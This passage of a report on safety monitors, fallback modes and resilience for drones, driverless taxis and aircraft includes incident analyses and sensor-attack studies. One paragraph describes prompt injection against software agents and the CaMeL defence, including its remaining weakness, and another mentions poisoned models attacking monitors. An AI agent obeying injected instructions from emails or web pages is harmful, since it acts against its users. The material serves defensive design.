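|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in every run | No collisions, 10 routes finished |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes finished | No collisions, 1 route finished |
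| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, no routes finished | No collisions, 7 routes finished |

Lane information therefore raised the completion rate from 10% to 70% without a collision. In the lane-blocking scenario, both safe designs stopped because this learned system could not accept constraints and replan. In a second simulator, with a planner that could do both, the car finished 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested both directions of communication in one vehicle.

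These are clear gains in an easy setting, with daylight, clear weather and no traffic. The proof assumes that every sensor works and every obstacle is stationary. The independence condition also needs care when components are degraded. Even if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other, they use the same sensors, and in these tests a single network produced both outputs. Low sun shining into the camera could disrupt both. The bridge drone's designers would have to treat a shared camera as a possible source of common-cause failure before letting the fallback use anything computed from its images.

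### When the monitor receives false readings

Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* examines the assumption that the monitor has correct information. Suppose one set of sensors places the drone 5 metres from the girder and another places it at 1 metre, and an attacker could be controlling either set. The readings are the same whichever set the attacker controls, so the monitor must respond the same way. If it leaves the planner in charge, it may miss a real danger, but switching to the fallback may interrupt a safe flight.

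No algorithm can avoid this choice. Al-Eryani proves that, without noise, a monitor that intervenes only when the system has actually left its trigger set can guarantee safety against *q* corrupted channels if and only if the 2*q* condition from secure state estimation holds. In the proof that the condition is necessary, an attacker steers the system in a direction that only 2*q* channels reveal and falsifies half of those channels. The attacker must influence the unverified controller as well as the sensors, which is plausible if the controller is a poisoned model.

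Al-Eryani simulated the attack on a network of six mobile phone cells. The network could tolerate one corrupted channel, and the attacker controlled two. A load deviation above 1 counted as unsafe.

| Monitor | Switched to the fallback | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one state consistent with the readings, which the attacker selects | Never | 52.9 |
| Uses an ordinary least-squares estimate | Step 14 | 0.77 |
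| Switches whenever the consistent states disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Considers every consistent state | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| Considers every consistent state, but as of the start of the measuring period | Step 18 | 18.5 |

The monitor that considers every consistent state lists all the states that could have produced the readings with at most *q* corrupted channels, and switches if any of them lies outside the trigger set. Since the true state is on the list, the monitor cannot miss a real danger. It also waits longer than a monitor that switches at every disagreement, because it doesn't switch when the disagreement is between harmless states. The last row shows that the list must be updated, because the monitor needs several readings to work out the possible states and the system's state has changed by the time it has them.

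With noise, the list becomes wider. If the total noise over the measuring period is at most *n*, the safety-relevant quantity can vary across the list by at most

*D* = 2*n* ÷ *γ*

where *γ* measures how strongly that quantity affects the readings after the loss of any 2*q* channels. Suppose the unverified controller should be free to operate up to a deviation of 0.2, and the monitor switches at 0.3. The monitor avoids needless interruptions only if *D* is at most 0.1. In Al-Eryani's example *γ* was 0.913, so noise of 0.03 gave a width of 0.066, which fits, while noise of 0.1 gave 0.219, which does not. When *γ* falls to zero, the list grows without limit and the system stays in its fallback permanently.

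The attacker can therefore decide when the fallback takes over. For the bridge drone, a spoofer could no longer cause a collision but could still stop the inspection at will. The fallback also has to work for every state on the list. Braking helps whether the girder is 5 metres away or 1, but a fallback that backed away by 3 metres might hit something behind the drone if its position estimate were wrong.

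Designers can make the 2*q* condition easier to meet by requiring the monitor to determine only the quantities that affect whether the system is safe, rather than the whole state. The monitor then doesn't need to distinguish between states that agree on those quantities. In the six-cell network, the number of corrupted channels that the monitor could tolerate rose from one to two when only one cell's overload mattered, and to three when only the total load mattered. It stayed at one when three alternating cells mattered. Across 32 simulated networks, using the total load helped in 78% of cases, but it never helped in networks arranged as a one-way chain.

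On the drone, the equivalent would be to monitor the distance to the nearest steel instead of the full position. An attacker who shifts the drone's apparent position along the bridge then cannot affect the monitor's decision. This is valid only if the monitored quantity captures the whole hazard. A monitor that checked only height would be easier to protect, but it could not prevent a collision with a girder at the drone's height.

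Trusted sensors can make no difference until there are enough of them. In the same network, three trusted counters could make up for six corrupted channels, but knowing which two counters were trustworthy did not raise the number of corrupted channels the network could tolerate. Contrary to most people's intuition, two trusted counters in neighbouring cells did better than two placed far apart, though Al-Eryani warns that another network could show the opposite. It is therefore worth calculating where a trusted sensor would help before buying it. For the drone, a laser rangefinder that measures the distance to the steel directly may help more than several extra satellite receivers.

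Real attackers need an accurate model of the system, which is one obstacle the theorem leaves out. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model with 1% errors, traces of the attack exceeded the assumed noise in 92% of trials. With 0.5% errors, they did so in 76%. But correct readings do not help if the fallback is too weak. An attacker who added real load did no harm with 2 extra sessions per period, but with 5 the network became unsafe even though the monitor switched correctly. These figures come from small simulated networks, so the mechanisms will carry over to drones better than the numbers will.

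### How little to trust learned components

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the general argument for designs of this kind. Critical systems such as airliners need failure rates around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot demonstrate. Engineers therefore also rely on understanding how a system works and showing that it contains few or no faults. Nobody understands how learned models work well enough to do this. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should place as little trust in these models as possible and surround them with simpler components that engineers can verify.

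The argument works well when a simple component can check the safety property by itself. The paper's example is an unmanned aircraft that has to stay within a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check this, and a conventional guidance system can turn the aircraft back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a check possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

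Perception is the main difficulty, and Bloomfield and Rushby discuss it at length. A guard for a driverless car must locate pedestrians, and no simple verified program can do this reliably. If the guard uses the learned system's own list of objects, it will miss any pedestrian the learned system missed. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex-style layer around large general-purpose models. They likewise warn that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that later checks rely on, and they want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail.

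The 2018 collision in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona shows how such a description can fail. The car's sensors first detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never predicted a consistent path for her. A guard that relied on the predicted paths of objects would have had no reliable prediction to check.

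A simple guard can instead ignore what an object is and brake for anything solid ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is crude. Forward collisions are only one way a car can cause harm, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Frequent hard braking is also unacceptable, so the planner may have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the guard.

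Their answer is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. These have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within bounds while it continues to run, and a verified shutdown system. In a car, a second learned system with different sensors or software could watch for danger and change lanes early, so that the crude verified brake would intervene rarely enough to be tolerable. Nobody can show that the two learned systems fail independently, so the safety claim rests only on the brake.

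This only partly resolves the objection, because the brake still protects only against hazards it can detect and stop for. How much that leaves out depends on the surroundings. A bridge is easier than a city street because its girders are large, solid and fixed, and a laser scanner with a surveyed map covers most of them. Thin cables and people remain a hazard, so the designers must either trust the learned detector to some degree or restrict the flight, for example by closing the footpath during the inspection.

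### Software agents

The same approach can protect software agents, which may read malicious instructions in an email or web page and act on them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called CaMeL. One language model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside data. A second model reads the outside data but cannot use tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every action against written rules. Text in an email can then supply a value, such as a date, but cannot add a step to the program. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge). Someone has to write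 the rules, and an attacker can still supply a false value that the rules allow, such as the wrong date for a meeting.

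## Reduced modes and safe stops

A fallback controller that brakes a drone to a hover can prevent a collision, but the drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and the component that caused the problem may not recover. Designers therefore have to plan what the drone does next. A *reduced mode* is a planned way of operating with fewer functions or tighter limits after the system loses a component. A *safe state* is a condition, such as parked or landed, in which the remaining risk is acceptable.

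### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

A *fail-safe* system moves to a safe state when something fails. In a lift, for example, a brake grips the guide rails if the car starts to fall. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its essential functions after a failure, usually with spare components. Airliners need fail-operational flight controls because they cannot stop in mid-air. *Graceful degradation* means giving up functions in steps, the least important first.

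Most autonomous systems need both fail-safe and fail-operational behaviour. Landing is a fail-safe response for the bridge drone, but the motors, the inertial unit and a height sensor must be fail-operational at least until it touches down. The inspection camera can switch off. After a failure, a car needs only brakes to stop in its lane, but to pull over to a better stopping place it also needs steering and a correct picture of what is around it.

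### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls a car's safe state a *minimal risk condition*, meaning a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system issues a request, while at level 4 the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

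Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not minimize risk in any objective sense, and that the standard explicitly excludes safety from its scope. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the concept needs a minimum requirement for what counts as such a stop. Without one, a car that halts in a busy lane may satisfy the definition. Smith would arguably classify a car as level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in live traffic in a way a human driver would not.

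A minimum standard for safe stops would be hard to write, because the best available stop depends on what still works. A car with broken steering may only be able to stop in its lane. A workable standard would have to be relative to the alternatives the car still had.

### Modes for the inspection drone

A mode table sets out these decisions before the flight. The drone's table might look like this:

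| Mode | Components lost | Still permitted | Trigger | Before normal operation resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Inspection at 1 metre per second | None | Not applicable |
| Slow | Obstacle detector | Photographs at half speed, using the laser scanner, away from mapped cables | Monitor flags 5 of the last 10 images | No flagged images for 30 seconds |
| Hold | Satellite position | Hovering beside the marker on the pillar | No signal for 1 second, or a residual alarm | Satellite and marker positions agree within 1 metre for 30 seconds |
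| Return | Radio link | Flight along a surveyed route to a landing site | No valid message for 5 seconds | Link steady for 20 seconds, and the operator confirms |
| Land | Any two of these, or the marker during Hold | Descent only | Second loss, or 2 seconds without the marker | An engineer checks the drone on the ground |

Three components, each either working or lost, give eight combinations. The last row covers the four with more than one loss, so every combination has a planned response.

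The last mode has to work with the fewest components. Suppose the drone is hovering 12 metres up in Hold mode when it loses sight of the marker. After two seconds it starts to descend at 2 metres per second, and it lands six seconds later. It has then gone eight seconds without a good position, which is within the ten seconds for which the designers could promise that it would not drift into a girder five metres away.

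The return of a signal should not be enough for a system to resume normal operation. A spoofer may jam the satellite signal and then supply a strong, clear, false one. If the drone resumed normal flight as soon as reception returned, the attacker would control its position estimate. The table therefore requires the satellite position to agree with the marker, which the spoofer cannot move.

Counting losses also has a weakness, because one jammer may block both the radio link and the satellite signal. The drone would then go straight to Land, even though it can still see the marker and could safely hover for a while in case the jamming stops. The designers could add a row for that pair of losses, but they must test every row they add, and the operator has to remember it.

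### Switching back and forth

A system can switch rapidly between two modes when a measurement hovers around the threshold. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of a display that shows green above 50% and red otherwise, so small fluctuations around 50% make it flicker. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which uses two separate thresholds, as on the balancing pendulum.

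Suppose the drone slows down when its measured visibility falls below 12 metres and speeds up again when it rises above 12, and the true visibility is exactly 12 metres. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, half of them fall below the threshold. With ten independent checks a second, the drone changes mode about five times a second. If it may speed up again only when the reading exceeds 15 metres, noise would have to produce an error of six standard deviations to trigger the change, which happens about once in a billion checks, or once every three years of continuous flight.

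A delay can do the same job. If the drone needs 30 good readings in a row before it speeds up, the chance that any particular run of 30 readings will qualify is 1 in 2³⁰, also about one in a billion. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a patch of clear air could produce 30 good readings in three seconds. Separate thresholds handle such slow changes better, but they keep the drone slow whenever visibility settles between 12 and 15 metres. Designers can combine the two methods, but the delay should apply mainly to the return to normal operation, because waiting to enter the safer mode prolongs the danger.

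Rapid switching can also destabilise a machine whose modes are all stable, because each change may add a disturbance before the last one has died away. It affects people too. In an imaginary air traffic control example, Larwood and colleagues list a frequently changing recommendation as a failure in itself, and they trace how such failures can lead controllers to ignore the system or follow it without understanding it. An attacker who can trigger mode changes at will could cause the same confusion, so the designers might keep the drone in its reduced mode after, say, three changes in five minutes, until the operator releases it.

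### A car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise released. The times start when the taxi hit her:

- 0 seconds: The taxi hits the pedestrian at about 30 kilometres an hour. Its software detects a collision but classifies it as a side impact.
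- 1.78 seconds: The taxi stops with the pedestrian underneath.
- 1.83 seconds: It starts to pull over, in order to reach its minimal risk condition.
- Within 5 seconds: Remote staff connect to the taxi while it is still moving.
- 5.8 seconds: A wheel slips because of the trapped pedestrian. This puts the taxi into a degraded mode that slows it to a stop.
- 8.8 seconds: The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

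Without the wheel slip, the taxi might have driven up to 30 metres. According to Reuters, the engineering firm Exponent found no problem with the taxi's sensors or maintenance and concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. The fallback worked as intended, but it was based on a wrong description of the collision.

Cruise's engineers had designed the taxi to pull over after a side impact, so they could predict that it would, but the pedestrian and bystanders could not. Remote staff connected too late to prevent it. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. He recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone underneath.

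California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one stated reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles and updated their software.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

The opposite problem arose in San Francisco two years later, on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases a taxi also requested confirmation from a remote assistant and waited for the answer before proceeding.

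Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its taxis operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For several hours they crossed junctions with dark signals without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, replies slowed, and some taxis stayed stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the taxi drove on by itself after over 96% of them. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The taxis also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

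The remaining stops hindered emergency services, according to the city. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The agency considers its figures incomplete because staff had more urgent work than recording incidents.

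Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They could fall behind quickly if demand slightly exceeded their capacity. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could handle 140 requests a minute. At 150 requests a minute, 7% above capacity, the queue would grow by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 taxis would be waiting, and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach the front. In practice, taxis stuck in the queue would send fewer new requests, which would slow its growth.

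Waymo's engineers could predict that a single taxi would wait for an answer, but it was much harder to foresee how hundreds of taxis would behave while waiting for answers from the same small group of people. Dispatchers could not find out when a particular taxi would move. The city's filing describes an earlier warning, an evening in June 2025 when dispatchers called the same hotline five times without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

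Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. A Waymo director told a city hearing that the company can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that taxis there no longer need to ask at every dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the bottleneck by giving up a safety check, which is reasonable if the taxis handle dark junctions as well as their record that day suggests.

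### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau (2012), describes a degradation that was survivable on its own. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". Valid speeds returned within about a minute.

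A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. In normal law, the computers prevent a stall however far back the pilot pulls the stick. Alternate law removes that protection because the computers can no longer rely on the speed readings. The pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

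The crew had a message about the change of mode, and one co-pilot read out the words "alternate law". But neither co-pilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and the BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they had stalled.

The stall warning made matters worse. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the readings it relied on as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A monitor that stops sounding in the most extreme conditions can discourage the correct action.

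Airbus's engineers could predict exactly what the controls would do in alternate law, and the manuals described it. This knowledge was of little use to the crew at night, in turbulence, with several alarms sounding. European regulators ordered airlines to replace that model of speed probe within months. The BEA also recommended more practice in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the wing's angle to the air.

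### Where stopping is safe

A safe state depends on the place, the traffic and what has just happened. A rule to always pull over would have been wrong for Cruise's taxi, which moved when it should have stayed where it was. Some of Waymo's taxis stayed put when they needed to move, so a rule to always stop at once would also have been wrong.

A rule with more conditions, however, relies more heavily on perception, which may be what has failed. Designers can limit this problem by choosing conditions that simple sensors can check. Cruise's taxi correctly detected a collision and misjudged only its type. A cruder rule, such as "after any collision, stay still until a person approves a move", would have kept it in place, but vehicles following that rule would block a lane after every minor bump.

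Designers can also make some decisions in advance. For each part of the route, the bridge drone's flight plan could store a landing site that surveyors have checked on the ground. Over the river, designers might accept losing the drone in the water because nobody is underneath. Over the footpath, landing straight down is safe only if the operator has closed the path. Designers can plan less in advance for cars, because a lay-by that was empty in the morning may be full in the afternoon.

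### Fleets that stop together

Suppose each of 800 taxis is stuck 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average eight are stuck at once, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a city that can deal with 25 stuck taxis will practically never have too many. But if the taxis share software, a network or a group of remote assistants, a common-cause failure can stop much of the fleet at once.

This happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Nobody was injured. Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026) reports that more than a hundred cars stalled, some of them on overpasses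 and elevated roads, and that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

A column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that 80 to 100 cars were affected and describes several rear-end collisions. It attributes the incident to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response of stopping on the spot. If that is right, the cars were designed as though losing the connection was more dangerous than standing still on a ring road. The explanation remains unconfirmed, because Baidu had published neither the cause nor its remedies by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

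San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide a few weeks after the stoppage and allowed them again in July. In August, Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan that FintecDaily describes as mainly outlying areas with simpler roads. A draft national standard would require cars to cope by themselves when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

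Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo taxis in San Francisco also ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Waymo's changes after the power cut dealt with dark traffic lights, but a fleet can stop for many other reasons.

A shared connection can stop a fleet, but it also lets an operator tell every car about a power cut at once. Cars that share a weakness do not always stop together, as most of Waymo's taxis kept crossing dark junctions in December. The danger is greatest when a shared service fails and every car responds by stopping immediately. Designers can reduce this danger by having each car finish a short, safe manoeuvre without the service, such as driving to the next side street. They can also test the response for its effects across the whole fleet, because a stop that is acceptable for one car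 may block a city when a hundred cars do it.

### Who needs to know about a mode change

The Air France 447 accident suggests that people can predict a system's behaviour after a mode change only if they know about the change and understand what it means. This knowledge matters most for people who must act on the change or keep out of the system's way. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground, works even when the pilot is unconscious because it doesn't need the pilot to do anything.

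For the drone's operator, the message "No satellite position. Landing in 8 seconds unless the marker returns" is more useful than "Hold mode" because it includes the consequence and the time left. Regular practice also helps, because an operator may otherwise first encounter a rare mode in an emergency.

Firefighters and pedestrians have no screen showing them what a driverless taxi is doing. In San Francisco, firefighters may first try to direct a stalled taxi with hand signals, then speak to the company through the vehicle's outside speaker, and finally move the taxi themselves. Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency. An outside display showing whether a stopped taxi is about to move would help them, but only if the display also worked in the reduced mode.

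### Handing control to a person

Many designs use a human operator as the last fallback. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control from an automated car when asked, with no emergency. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading.

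Drivers still need time to steady their steering after they take the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, another simulator study, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that this took about 35 to 40 seconds from when the automation handed over control.

Drone operators may be faster or slower than these drivers, but the range of the drivers' response times is still a reason for caution. An average person might respond within the drone's ten-second limit for operating without satellite navigation, but the slowest would not. The drone therefore has to begin descending without waiting for instructions, and let the operator change the plan. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) notes more generally that people may unexpectedly have to step in for degraded AI without the time or resources to do so.

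### Relying on remote staff

Most driverless car companies use remote staff to advise the car, not to drive it. A remote assistant might confirm that a junction is clear or suggest a way around an obstacle, but the car's software still controls the steering and brakes. Tesla's staff, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven American companies.

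The case for remote assistance is strongest once the car has stopped in an acceptable place. A few seconds' delay then does little harm, and a person may recognise a situation that is new to the software. One assistant can also serve many cars. The Cruise collision gives some support to this argument, since remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened. If the taxi had stayed still until they approved a move, it probably would not have dragged the pedestrian.

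Remote help is less suitable for urgent decisions. The companies that answered Markey's office reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. At Motional, video took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and the reply took 80. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 5 metres in those 380 milliseconds, not counting the time the assistant needs to decide. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

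Assistants can also be wrong. All the companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Smith raises the opposite possibility, that a car might reject every suggestion and remain stuck.

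The most serious objection is that remote assistance may fail when cars need it most. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks. An earthquake could do far more damage. Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake properly. Extra staff would shorten the queue for assistance in a power cut but could not help a car with no connection.

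The companies' dependence on remote staff is also hard to judge. All seven refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Without these figures, a city cannot calculate how large an emergency would overload the service.

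Designers can reasonably rely on remote staff to get a stopped car moving again, but the car has to reach an acceptable stop without them. Similarly, the bridge drone's operator may decide whether to resume the inspection or choose a better landing site, but the drone must be able to land safely if the operator never answers.

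## Completing the mission with what still works

A drone that lands after every fault protects the people under the bridge, but the engineers don't get their photographs. *Resilience* is the ability to keep or regain useful function after a disruption. It differs from safety, because a parked drone is safe but does nothing useful. It also differs from robustness, because a robust drone hardly changes its behaviour in a strong wind, whereas a resilient one may lose a function for a while and then regain it.

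### How much of the mission survives

A simple measure of resilience is the share of the planned mission value that a system has delivered by time *t*:

*R*(*t*) = value delivered by time *t* ÷ value planned by time *t*

Suppose the drone is meant to take 100 equally useful photographs in 20 minutes, but its satellite receiver fails after six minutes, when it has taken 30. If it lands at once, its *R* at the planned finish is 30%. If it continues at half speed, taking 2.5 photographs a minute, it has 65 by the planned finish and 80 when its battery forces it to land six minutes later. If the team has to reopen the river to boats after 20 minutes, the *R* for continuing is 65%, not 80%.

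Some systems provide a continuous service with no end point. *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024) reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl where one group considered a robot that serves patients in a hospital waiting room. The group borrowed measures from control theory, such as how long the service takes to settle after a disruption, and how far and for how long it stays below an acceptable level. For example, if the robot should serve at least eight patients an hour but serves only four an hour for half an hour, it falls two patients short. A robot that serves six an hour for a full hour also falls two short, so a designer who cares how far the service drops needs more than one measure.

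### When continuing is worth the risk

The persistent drone delivers more, but it also flies for longer with a worse position estimate. One way to compare the two drones is to subtract a penalty for harm:

score = *R* − *wp*

Here *p* is the probability of a serious accident after the fault, and *w* is the number of complete inspections that would be as valuable as avoiding one such accident. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000 for the cautious drone and 1 in 1,000 for the persistent one. Using their final shares of 30% and 80%, the persistent drone scores higher if

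0.8 − 0.001*w* > 0.3 − 0.0001*w*

which means *w* must be below about 556. Over a closed riverbank, the worst accident might destroy a drone worth ten inspections, so the drone should continue. Over an open footpath the accident might kill someone. If the designers set *w* at 10,000, the cautious drone scores −0.7 and the persistent one −9.2, so the drone should land.

The comparison changes again if the team can come back. Suppose a second flight next week would take the missing 70 photographs with an accident risk of 2 in 10,000. Landing early and returning then produces all the photographs at a total risk of about 3 in 10,000, which is better than getting 80 photographs at a risk of 10 in 10,000, whatever the value of *w*. Continuing the mission is worthwhile mainly when delay would cause harm, for example when a flood has damaged the bridge and ambulances are waiting to cross.

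Under a weighted score, a valuable enough mission can justify any risk. Burton and colleagues describe a different approach, which sets a maximum risk above which a system counts as unsafe and a minimum utility below which it is no longer useful. With a maximum risk of 5 in 10,000, the persistent drone would have to land however valuable the photographs were. During an attack, the designers have no reliable value for *p* and need a worst-case bound instead.

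### Replacing a lost sensor

A system can sometimes calculate what a lost sensor would have measured. In *Software-based realtime recovery from sensor attacks on robotic vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues use a model of the vehicle to predict each sensor's readings. When an attacker corrupts a sensor, the vehicle switches to the prediction, which they call a software sensor. But a prediction contains no new information about the outside world, so it cannot show that a gust has just pushed a drone sideways.

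A camera can supply that information. Visual navigation without satellites works roughly as follows:

1. The software finds distinctive points, such as rivet heads, in one image.
2. It finds the same points in the next image and measures how far they have shifted.
3. It uses the inertial unit to remove the part of the shift that comes from the drone's rotation.
4. It converts the rest into metres and adds this to the previous position.

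For a camera facing a flat surface, the conversion is

movement = distance to the surface × shift in pixels ÷ focal length in pixels

If the steel is 5 metres away, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the points shift by 40 pixels, the drone has moved 0.2 metres. The errors add up with the distance flown, so if they come to 1% of it, 60 metres of flight adds 0.6 metres of error. With the inertial unit alone, the drone could be up to 27 metres off after thirty seconds. The drone can remove the accumulated error whenever its camera recognises a surveyed marker.

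The method needs a fixed, detailed surface. A camera pointing down at a river may measure the water's movement instead of the drone's. Identical bays of steelwork can also cause errors. If the bays are three metres long and the software matches a rivet to the corresponding one in the next bay, the estimated position will be three metres off. Glare could disrupt navigation and obstacle detection at the same time, because both use the same cameras.

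A drone in a group can also get its position from its neighbours. In simulations by Park and Yoo, a spoofer gradually shifted a swarm's satellite-derived positions by up to 3.6 metres. Drones with a trusted reference, such as visible landmarks, kept their position error to 0.45 metres. Drones without one measured their distances to the others and kept their position error to 0.56 metres. In a separate test, the error was 0.31 metres when 25% of the sources were compromised and 2.27 metres when half were.

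### Jamming and lost links in the field

Airlines and armies have faced jamming on a large scale. In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because the airport's approach procedures required satellite navigation, and interference had disrupted it. The aircraft could still fly safely, but they couldn't complete the trip. Finnair suspended the route for about a month, until the airport had an approach procedure that worked without satellites.

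By 2025, Russian and Ukrainian forces were both flying drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. A jammer cannot block the video and commands inside the cable, but the spool adds weight, and the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Some other military drones use a learned model to keep following a target that the operator has already selected if the radio link fails. A stored route and surveyed markers suit the bridge drone better than a cable, which could wrap around a girder.

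### Recovering after a sensor attack

An attacked sensor is harder to replace than a dead one because its false readings have already affected the controller. Most drones use a PID controller, which calculates its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. In *PID-Piper*, Dash, Li and colleagues (2021) found that such controllers overreact to attacks. When they fed false satellite positions to a real drone, its position error stayed below 0.2 metres, but its roll angle swung between −10 and 20 degrees.

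Their system, PID-Piper, runs a neural network beside the ordinary controller. The network learned to imitate the controller's normal output using inputs less sensitive to attacks. When the two outputs differ too much, the network takes over until the attack ends. The researchers counted a mission as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling. PID-Piper completed 25 of 30 simulated missions under attacks on the satellite receiver or gyroscope, and none of the other five ended in a crash. Vehicles using the researchers' own version of Choi and colleagues' software sensors completed four missions and crashed or stalled in 11. On three real vehicles, PID-Piper succeeded in about 87% of missions and used about 6% more processor time.

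The same research group's next system, DeLorean, handles attacks on several sensors at once. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, describe how it works:

1. During normal operation, the vehicle records its estimated state in successive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, long enough for its detector to notice most slow attacks.
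2. When the detector raises an alarm, DeLorean discards the current window and keeps the previous one, which it treats as trustworthy.
3. It checks which parts of the state have been changing abnormally fast and identifies the sensors responsible.
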